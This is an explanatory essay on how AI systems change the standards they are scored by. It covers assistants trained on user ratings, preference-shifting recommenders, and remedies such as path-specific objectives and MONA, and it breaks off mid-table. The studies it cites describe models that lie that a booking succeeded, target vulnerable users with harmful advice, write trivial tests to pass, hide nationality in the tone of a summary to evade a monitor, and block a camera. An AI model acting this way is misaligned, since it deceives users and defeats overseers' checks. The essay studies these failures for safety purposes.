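Excluding the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. Evaluators could mistake a similar rise after a benchmark repair for progress by the agents, so the results should list the repair separately.

Tests that don't match the prompt also reward the wrong behaviour. If a test requires an order that the prompt doesn't mention, an agent that follows the prompt will probably fail, while one that reads the test file will pass. Training on such tasks could therefore teach an agent to look for the test before doing the work.

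### Assistants trained on user approval

An assistant that learns from its users' ratings can influence its graders directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such training. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking a trip, advice on risky choices, and political questions.

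In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the assistant learned instead to change the request to one it could satisfy. It talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

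In the advice setting, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice. The simulated users then made that choice more often and, by design, enjoyed it and rated the assistant more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An evaluator who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on these tests but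 did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

No real users took part, but a similar problem reached the public in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials rated it well. The trials weren't an independent check, because they relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI thinks several changes in the update may have combined to produce the flattery.

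*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, explains how user ratings can mislead. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict ratings scores long answers higher than useful questions. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the ratings also reward flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predicted ratings and now use them only to help rank candidate answers.

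Zhang and colleagues' models sided more readily with everyone when users' goals were hidden, so whether an assistant singles people out seems to depend on what it can learn about them. The effect remained when the researchers replaced users' emotional reactions with a general rating of the conversation, although that rating still reflected how users had responded. They also tested six publicly released models trained for empathy, and five sided more often than their original versions with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. These models differed from the originals in several ways, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users was responsible.

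An evaluator should report results separately for different kinds of user, including people who are in the wrong and ask to be told so. It also helps to measure a model's conduct separately from its effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in the United States, Britain and India, recording how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change.

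### A checking procedure

The checks below are in the order an evaluator would need them. The first two have to be ready before the agent starts work.

1. **Lock the tests.** Keep the tests and grader where the agent can't change them, and the answers where it can't read them. Before grading, restore the original test files and delete any that the agent added, as Luo and colleagues did in one of their repairs. It is worth having another agent attack the setup first. Luo and colleagues cite a project in which one agent looked for exploits, a second blocked them, and a third made sure that honest solutions still passed. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of attacks from 62 percent to zero.

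2. **Add hidden second checks.** Someone who hasn't seen the agent's work should write these from the original request. A second person should then confirm that each check follows from the request, or the hidden checks may have the same fault as the sorting test. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may have fitted its work to the visible ones. Give the agent few scores from the hidden checks, because agents have reconstructed hidden answers from repeated feedback.

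3. **Compare the request with the delivered work.** Go through the user's original words one requirement at a time and find each in the finished product, without relying on the agent's summary. This would have revealed the missing "1.0" and the repository that nobody cloned. With an assistant, compare what the user first asked for with what they finally accepted, and count the requests that they simplified or abandoned along the way.

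4. **Read the traces.** Read passing runs as well as failures, and include a random sample of those that an automated detector cleared. Give more weight to commands, files and tool results than to the agent's explanations. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

5. **Rerun the tasks under a stricter protocol.** Use the same agent and the same tasks, but remove the project history, internet access or whatever else offered a shortcut. Repeat the known shortcut to confirm that it fails, then let the agent make fresh attempts and judge any passes by the original standard. A few attempts aren't enough. If each has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy of the answer, four attempts will all miss it 54 percent of the time, and it takes 20 to bring that below 5 percent.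 The stricter protocol may also take away legitimate help. Without internet access, Fable 5 couldn't install an ordinary software library for the robot task and had to write its own file reader. The evaluator should install such tools beforehand, because otherwise the drop in the score will exaggerate how much the agent had relied on the shortcut.

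## Deciding whether a changed standard is acceptable

An evaluator can restore test files that an agent altered, but can't restore readers' earlier idea of a good story after a recommender has chosen their stories for a year. If the news site's readers now say they prefer its new front page to the old one, their approval doesn't show whether the recommender has learned to find better stories or has changed their tastes to match whatever it delivers.

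The same problem comes up in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes up an objection that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later raised. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they will judge it legitimate afterwards, but only because their values have changed. Pettigrew's stricter test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people would be happy with either choice after some life-changing decisions, so their later judgment favours neither option.

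### A decision process in which the judge can change

The standard model of a system that acts in steps is the **Markov decision process**. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the chance of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function stays the same, so using this model means assuming that the person the system serves judges step 100 by the same standard as step 1.

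Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their **dynamic reward Markov decision process** adds a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects the person's judgments, including preferences, beliefs and moods. (In earlier sections, θ stood for a model or for a user's interests.) The transition function becomes

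T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

so an action can change the person as well as the situation. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent what last year's reader would think of this year's front page.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The two Bobs score these actions as follows:

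| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob isn't yet a believer when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant influence yields −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing yields 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system should leave Bob alone. With three they are 100 and 30, so it should convert him.

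The original Bob would score those three steps of influence at −300 and three steps of inaction at 30. The believer would score the influence at 300 and the inaction at −300. A decision process has **normative ambiguity** when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him the content is best according to the original Bob, while always showing it is best according to the believer.

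The totals are meaningful only if a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer, and nobody has a way to check that. One could object that the numbers are rigged, because an original Bob who really hated the idea of becoming a believer would give it a score low enough to outweigh all the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again, without end.

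Most people would probably still side with the original Bob, but the paper gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. In this case, people may be inclined to side with the energized Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers can't favor both the original Bob and the energized Diana, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description would distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

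### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what a well-behaved system should maximize. The table shows what the system should do under each one for Bob, starting from his original state, and for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to become a poet. Derek's assistant could motivate him to do so, but he would then hate being a poet.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
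|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Convert him | Push him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
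| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Real-time reward and final reward encourage influence most directly. Final reward needs only a single step to favour converting Bob, because Bob the believer scores his own conversion at 100. Real-time reward can even favour changes that nobody wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person originally gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, but once influenced gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. The person prefers inaction in both states, yet the system gains by influencing them at every step but the last, because the influenced person scores everything 20 points higher.

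These two notions resemble existing training methods. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks over time counts each click as the user makes it, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on human feedback usually learn from people's comparisons of finished responses, which is closer to final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter. The resemblance is loose because these methods weren't designed with changing preferences in mind.

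Judging everything by the initial standard protects the original Bob, but it can also cause **lock-in**, in which a system holds a person to the standard they had at the start. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. If he later loses his belief by chance, it will convert him again over his objections. Periodic retraining may not help, because a Bob whom the system has kept as a believer will ask it to continue. Using the initial standard can also lead a system to change people. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet whatever it does to him, so the system makes him one and then keeps encouraging him, even though he now scores every step at −10.

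The natural shifts notion is related to the safe shifts used to test recommenders before launch. It avoids some lock-in, but it gives up on helping people improve more than they would have alone, and it still pushes Derek. Myopic reward removes the incentive to convert Bob, but a short optimization horizon leaves other incentives, such as showing clickbait that pleases readers now and disillusions them later. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right judge, but it doesn't help them make that choice.

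ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy is **unambiguously desirable** if every reachable version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total under policy π as scored by θ, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one version of the person without doing worse for another. ParetoUD can permit influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, so the case is normatively ambiguous, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows either career.

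For Bob and Diana, though, only inaction passes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect the rule to recommend inaction often in real situations, which would make it useless for a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues concede the point, but suggest that if no action by a system would pass, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

The examples are tiny and prove only that each notion can fail, not how often it would. But they already assume complete knowledge of how people judge and how they change, so better data won't remove the failures. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgment counts.

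### Why standards should be able to move

Some changes of standard are improvements, as when the thermometer replaced touch for judging temperature. Some experiences also teach people things they could not have learned beforehand, and can change what they most want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. A person who hasn't had such an experience is a poor judge of it, which is a reason not to always trust the earlier standard.

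Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to examine what happens when assistants hold people to their past values. In the model, conditions in society change, and people do better when their values fit the new conditions. Each person learns from experience at rate w. Their assistant updates its picture of their values at rate λ, and its influence pulls them back toward that picture with strength α. If conditions change steadily at speed v, a person's values end up behind by

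v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

Without the assistant, the lag would be v / w, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. The model's default values for α and λ are both 0.1, which doubles the lag. If α is 0.5 and λ stays at 0.1, the lag is six times as long as it would be without the assistant.

The gap between a person's values and the assistant's picture of them is v / λ, which doesn't depend on α. An assistant that keeps someone far behind changing conditions therefore seems to match their values as well as one that barely influences them. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when this gap is wide. After a large, sudden change in conditions, simulated people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

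Much of the model's conclusion is built into its assumptions that the assistant can only pull people toward their past and that the best values are always those that suit current conditions. Adapting to those conditions would count as success even if a recommender had changed them. Faster updating shortens the lag in the model, but outside it, an assistant that quickly adopts whatever its user now wants could run into the problem with real-time reward. The model does show how a well-meant anchor can do harm while satisfaction stays high. A task record could become such an anchor if a site used it to hold readers to their old tastes instead of to let them see what has changed.

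*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences were unstable over time, argues that if only some changes deserve to count, the evaluator needs to know how each change came about. A later judgment is a better guide than an earlier one if it reflects more thought about the information, but it may be a worse guide if it reflects less.

### If there never was one original task

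A deeper objection is that the evaluator has no original standard to go back to. Kanwal and Tran review a large body of research on how people form preferences while they act. The philosopher John Dewey argued that people don't choose their goals in advance, but find and adjust them along the way. The psychologist Geoffrey Saxe found that people work out what counts as success as they coordinate with others and use shared tools. The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although both gave the same information. On this view, the survey that recorded the news site's "original standard" also helped create it.

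This is a good reason not to treat the earlier standard as correct just because it came first. But an evaluator can learn a lot without finding anyone's true preferences. If the evaluator gives readers the same survey about the same front pages a year apart, the wording influences both sets of answers, and a large difference between them still needs explaining. A holdout group also helps, because its readers have been forming their preferences over the same year without the new recommender. The evaluator can then ask each group to rank the same results, as Taylor's possible selves did, without deciding which group has the real standard.

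None of this shows which standard is better. Comparing a system with having no system can also mislead if people were already badly served. Kanwal and Tran point out that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that it may be fairer to compare an AI tutor with a human tutor.

### Preferences about preferences

A **meta-preference** is a preference about another preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) that only meta-preferences can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they seem to be missing out. A recipe site that gave them this taste would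 be doing them a favour, but a rule against shifting preferences would forbid it. People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome a change that comes from their own learning and resent one that somebody else engineered without permission.

Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a burger restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not whether they want to be healthy. A site can also ask about meta-preferences in advance. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item might change them and ask whether they mind, much as film ratings warn viewers.

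To ask that question, the site would need to forecast the change, and current forecasts of preference shifts are poor. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people can't consent to influence they are unaware of, and that even a system's designers may not understand how it affects people.

The most serious difficulty is that a system can change meta-preferences too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for satisfying her in future, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and no longer feels guilty about it. An evaluator who asked only the later Alice would find that her preferences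 and meta-preferences fully agreed.

The economist David George argued in 2001 that second-order preferences can still be a basis for judging someone's welfare as long as they don't change along with first-order ones. If readers have come to like short stories but still wish, as they did before launch, that they read longer ones, that wish is useful evidence. If both preferences have changed, and only among readers who had the recommender, the evaluator can't learn much from either about whether the change was welcome. The most reliable evidence is what readers said before launch about the kinds of change they would accept, so it belongs in the task record.

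### Questions for judging a changed standard

No formula decides every case, but four questions narrow most of them down.

- Do the old and new standards agree on the result? Ask people who hold each one to compare the system's results with what they would have had without it. If both prefer the system's results, the evaluator doesn't have to decide which standard is right. This is the thought behind ParetoUD, and it is the best place to start.
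- Who agreed, when, and to what? Agreement before the change counts for more than approval afterwards, and agreement to a trial with an easy way out counts for more than agreement to something people couldn't yet picture. It counts for less if it rested on a mistake. One of Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraints is that a system should not increase the factual errors that shape what people want.
- Who bears the cost? The people who approve may not be the ones who pay, as when customers get faster deliveries and warehouse workers get more minor injuries. Readers who left the site count as well.
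- Can it be undone? The only way to be sure is to try it with a few people. When researchers turned off X's algorithm for some users, their political views did not move back.

If people can reverse a change, they can undo it after misjudging any of the other three criteria. The hardest change to defend is a lasting one that leaves people worse off without their agreement.

### A front page that readers learned to like

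Suppose the news site's old front page, A, led with long local reports, many of them about the council. The recommender has gradually replaced those reports with short summaries, and the result is page B. The figures in this example are invented.

Before launch, 32 percent of readers preferred B to A when the site showed them both. A year later, 61 percent of readers with the new recommender prefer B, compared with 36 percent of those in the holdout. Preference for B rose 29 points among the recommender's readers, and about 4 of those points would probably have happened anyway. Readers in the holdout still hold something close to the old standard. The recommender has made the page worse by that standard and better by the new one.

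Nobody agreed to the change. In a survey before launch, 70 percent of readers said they would be glad if the site interested them in new subjects, but only 20 percent said the same about getting used to shorter stories. The change may still be good for many of them, since they spend less time reading and say they feel as well informed as before. But they do worse than the holdout on a short quiz about the council's decisions, so they approve of B partly because they overestimate how much they know.

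The change also harms people who don't read the site. The editor cut the council reports from five a week to two as fewer readers opened them, so fewer people now watch how the council spends residents' money. Residents who don't read the site had no say in this, and readers' approval of B can't make up for that.

The site shows page A again to 500 randomly chosen readers for two months to find out whether the change can be undone. The share who prefer B falls from 61 percent to 50, so their tastes have moved partway back. The council reporting will be harder to restore, because one of the two reporters who did it has left.

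The panel that looks after the task record then tries a third page, C, which leads with summaries but links each one to a full report and restores the council coverage. In the holdout, 63 percent of readers prefer C to A, the original page, as do 74 percent of the recommender's readers. The majorities under both standards therefore agree about C, although they disagree about B. C still doesn't satisfy ParetoUD, which requires unanimity, because more than a third of the holdout would rather have A.

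The panel should adopt C, offer A and B as settings readers can choose, and not count the past year's rise in approval as an improvement in the recommender. It should also add the new standard to the task record. A year of page C will change readers' tastes too, so the holdout has to continue.

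## Limiting the incentive to change the task

Even after the news site adopts a front page that most readers like, its recommender can raise its score by narrowing their tastes. The site can address this through the objective the recommender is scored on, the learning algorithm, the system's powers, or the organization that sets the metric. A remedy in one of these areas may stop a system from changing people but still let it change its surroundings or the metric.

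### Taking a route out of the objective

A site's designers probably can't say which political views its readers should hold, and most would think it wrong to try. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world **delicate** if a reward for it is hard to specify and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Besides political views, their examples include the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence on purpose, and the machinery that computes the reward, since a system that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so. They propose giving the system no credit for anything it gains through its effects on the delicate part.

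Their basic causal diagram has four nodes. One arrow runs from the action A to S, the ordinary part of the world, such as the stories on the page. Another runs from A to Z, the delicate part, such as readers' tastes. S and Z each have an arrow to the reward R, so an action can raise the reward through the page or through the readers. Ordinary training scores an action a by R(S(a), Z(a)), which rewards both routes. A **path-specific objective** scores it by

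R(S(a), Z(ā))

where ā is a default action and Z(ā) is what readers' tastes would have been after it. Nothing the system does now can alter that second term, so it gains nothing by changing tastes.

The designers have to supply Z(ā). They can simulate readers under a policy they trust, forecast how tastes usually drift, or use today's tastes.

In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns the 10 points. An agent scored as if the person always stays on the path takes the long path instead. If one in ten of this agent's moves is random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average score to 1.43. This scoring removes the incentive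 to push the person in, but it doesn't give the agent an incentive to pull them out.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' tastes as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the site. Tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. The mix of readers changed about as fast as before. The researchers intended this, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. But a site using this setup could still gain by losing its unpredictable readers.

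A path-specific objective can cover people, surroundings or the performance measure, but only the parts that designers list. It also needs a simulator, because beyond a single step no experiment can measure the effect along one path alone. Designers therefore have to assume how readers would have changed.

### Penalizing a change or removing the reward for it

Designers could instead subtract points whenever the system changes its users. In an invented example that compares the two approaches, a recommender chooses what to show first for two months and is scored on clicks per reader.

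| Lead stories | First month | Second month | Second month, if tastes had not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied mix | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short summaries | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| Crime | 53 | 54 | 53 |

Under ordinary training, the recommender chooses summaries, which earn 108 clicks because readers get used to them. A path-specific objective replaces the second column with the third. Summaries then earn 96 and crime earns 106, so the recommender chooses crime. With a 10-point penalty for shifting tastes instead, the varied mix scores 100, summaries 98 and crime 97, so the recommender chooses the mix.

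In the example, removing the incentive stops the recommender from using summaries to train its readers. But the recommender still picks crime stories because readers already like them, and those stories shift readers' tastes as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in their simulation, where even random recommendations caused some drift because the simulated readers always grew more interested in whatever they saw. They call a delicate part of the world *stable* if it can withstand influence that the system has no incentive to exert, and their method is safe only where that holds. It is hard to prove that readers' tastes are stable, although one failed case can show that they are not.

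A penalty also covers side effects, but it can give the system a reason to keep people's preferences from changing. If a friend talks a reader into liking opera, a recommender penalized for any departure from the reader's original tastes would gain by talking the reader out of it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the first. Measuring the change in readers' tastes against a forecast of how they would have changed without the system reduces this problem, if the forecast is good.

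Kanwal and Tran propose a cap they call **bounded influence**, which limits how far and how quickly a system may move preferences from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. A cap allows small changes that a penalty would discourage, but a system that gains from shifting its users' preferences has an incentive to use the whole allowance.

Penalties also reduce engagement. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalized long-horizon recommender had the best combined score but achieved about 30 percent less engagement than its unpenalized counterpart. A recommender that considers only the next step is poorly equipped to avoid changing people because it can't foresee how its choices will change them. When penalized, such a recommender had a combined score of 12.90, compared with 16.05 for the one that planned ahead.

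If the main worry is that a system will learn to manipulate its users, removing the incentive is the better choice because it leaves people free to change. If good service itself causes harm, as when the stories that most interest someone also radicalize them, only a penalty or a cap will help, and both require measuring the shift. Penalties can also cover changes to things other than people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues relate theirs to earlier research on keeping systems from causing unwanted side effects in their surroundings. A warehouse, for example, could penalize its planning software for every shelf that workers have to bend to reach.

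### Shortening the horizon

Designers can also limit how far into the future the learning algorithm optimizes. A recommender trained only on the next click has no incentive to change its readers over a month. But YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

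Training a system over a short horizon limits what it can learn to do. If a form of influence takes 20 steps, a system trained over a 10-step horizon can't carry it out during training.

Second, the horizon determines whether influence is worthwhile. Suppose a campaign to change readers' tastes loses 30 clicks per reader at the start and then gains 5 a month. It breaks even after six months, so a recommender trained to maximize clicks over five months would leave readers alone, and one trained to maximize them over a year would run the campaign. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people who can change once and can't change back. If the best average reward per step after the change is higher than the best available without it, then some horizon is long enough to make the influence worthwhile. This holds however large the initial loss is, because the later gains eventually exceed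 it.

The third effect favours long horizons, because some influence brings a gain now and a loss later. Suppose a reader who trusts the site clicks 10 times on a visit with honest headlines and 12 times on one with clickbait. If clickbait misled the reader on the last visit, those numbers fall to 6 and 7. A recommender scored on one visit at a time always chooses clickbait and ends up with 7 clicks a visit. A recommender that plans over two visits compares honest headlines followed by clickbait (10 + 12 = 22 clicks) with clickbait both times (12 + 7 = 19 clicks), so it starts with honest headlines. It plans again before each visit and makes the same choice, so it gets 10 clicks a visit.

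No time horizon is therefore safe in general. A short horizon can discourage a system from changing people, its surroundings or the measure it is scored on, but only when the reward for the change arrives after the horizon ends. Deleting a test file is rewarded as soon as the test runs, so a short horizon does not discourage it. Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system optimizes, as Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed, and context swapping only partly fixes this.

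### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A system that ignores the future is of little use for a job with many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to let an overseer do the looking ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards expected to follow. Under MONA, training chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

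r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. If an action sets up some trick that pays off three steps later, it earns nothing for the trick unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick.

The researchers tested this in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA the same feedback in the first two:

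- **Writing tests.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on hidden tests.
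- **Judging loans.** The same model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an honest model could average at most 0.4. MONA reached roughly that. Ordinary training exceeded it by describing the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities than for others.
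- **Blocking a camera.** On a small grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

In the first and third settings, the agent affects how its performance is measured, by writing its own tests or disabling the sensor. In the loan case, the model evades a monitor, but the monitor may not have caused the evasion. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid the information in its tone.

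MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In an experiment where a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the outcome served as the approval, the summary writer learned to sway that copy through its tone. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results. The system still has an incentive to impress the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer.

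MONA's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as a step. Suppose a coding agent searches a project's history for the original fix and copies it, as some did in Luo and colleagues' recordings. MONA would have no effect on this if a developer treated the whole session as one step, but if each command were a step, an overseer could withhold approval from the search.

With MONA, the system won't learn good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA could have found it. If the overseer's approval were perfect, MONA would lose nothing. They also prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well a given expert would do from each position, the system does at least as well as that expert. In early 2025 they considered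 MONA probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended more monitoring instead.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested how much MONA's results depend on the source of its approval. Heath first checked the data released from the camera experiment. Ordinary training had led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA had led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. But MONA's approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced this policy with small models that had learned to recognize good and bad actions. The best version never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat. It is also weak evidence against learned approval, because Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, compared with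 about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

None of these experiments tested MONA on a system that changes people. Heath suggests recommender systems as a natural case because they can shift tastes through many small steps, but notes that the overseer would need to recognize what is really valuable to a user. If the overseer approved whatever keeps users clicking, the original problem would return.

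### Limiting what the system can touch

The most dependable way to protect the measure used to judge a system is to prevent the system from changing it. Training then doesn't need to remove the incentive to make that change. For example, an agent without permission to edit its tests can't weaken them, whatever it has learned, unless it finds a way around the restriction.

The protection has to suit the threat. Farquhar and colleagues compare two ways to stop someone from deleting a software project. Requiring them to type the project's name prevents accidental deletion but won't stop anyone who wants to delete it, whereas requiring a secret password guards against both. Similarly, a confirmation prompt that an agent can answer for itself guards only against accidents.

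People can also limit a system's power to change its surroundings if they can list what it may alter. A company could let its warehouse software choose which shelf to send but not how fast pickers must work. Such a list is hard to write for an agent that can use a whole computer, because there are usually many ways to reach the same result.

Limits on what a system can affect are least useful for protecting people, because a recommender can't do its job without choosing what readers see. A site can still reduce the recommender's influence, for example by leaving half the front page to editors. Hardt and colleagues' theorem implies that an operator with little performative power has little to gain from steering readers, so reducing that power helps even if nobody knows what the recommender has learned. But giving editors half the page may reduce the recommender's influence by less than half,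 since most clicks may go to the slots it keeps.

### Separating those who set the metric from those who pursue it

In the test-writing experiment, the same agent wrote the tests and then had to pass them, and ordinary training taught it to write easy ones. MONA left both jobs with the agent but stopped the reward for passing from influencing how it wrote the tests. Organizations can have the same problem when the people who set a metric are also rewarded for scoring well on it. They can get a similar separation by giving the two jobs to different people and not tying the metric-setters' bonuses to the score.

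At the news site, the recommender team would choose the model and its training. A separate group, such as the panel that keeps the task record, would choose the click formula, run the holdout and commission the reader surveys. That group should also compute the results from raw data, because the recommender team could otherwise influence them by deciding which clicks to log. But the people who know the system best would lose their say over how to measure it, and an outside group may choose a worse metric or take months to fix one.

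Separation mainly protects the standard used to judge performance. It can also address changes that managers make themselves, which no training method can do. But it works only if the separate group has authority, because a safety team that can only advise the people responsible for output can't protect the standard. Amazon's Project Soteria team, for example, could recommend policies to reduce injuries, but senior leaders were free to refuse them.

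It also helps to keep some measures out of training altogether, as the developers described in *CharacterFlywheel* partly did with predicted user ratings.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a system is popular, its owners will explain away bad results. This can happen even before launch. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, good ratings from trial users outweighed some testers' doubts. A rule written beforehand could have required a delay if testers had such doubts, however good the ratings were.

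Carroll and colleagues suggest a trigger of this kind for recommenders: if the predicted shift in preferences differs greatly from the shifts that designers consider safe, someone should investigate before the launch. A deployed system needs triggers too, and those for withdrawal should be stricter than those for review. The news site might adopt these, with invented limits:

| Measure | The panel reviews the system if | The old model returns if |
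|---|---|---|
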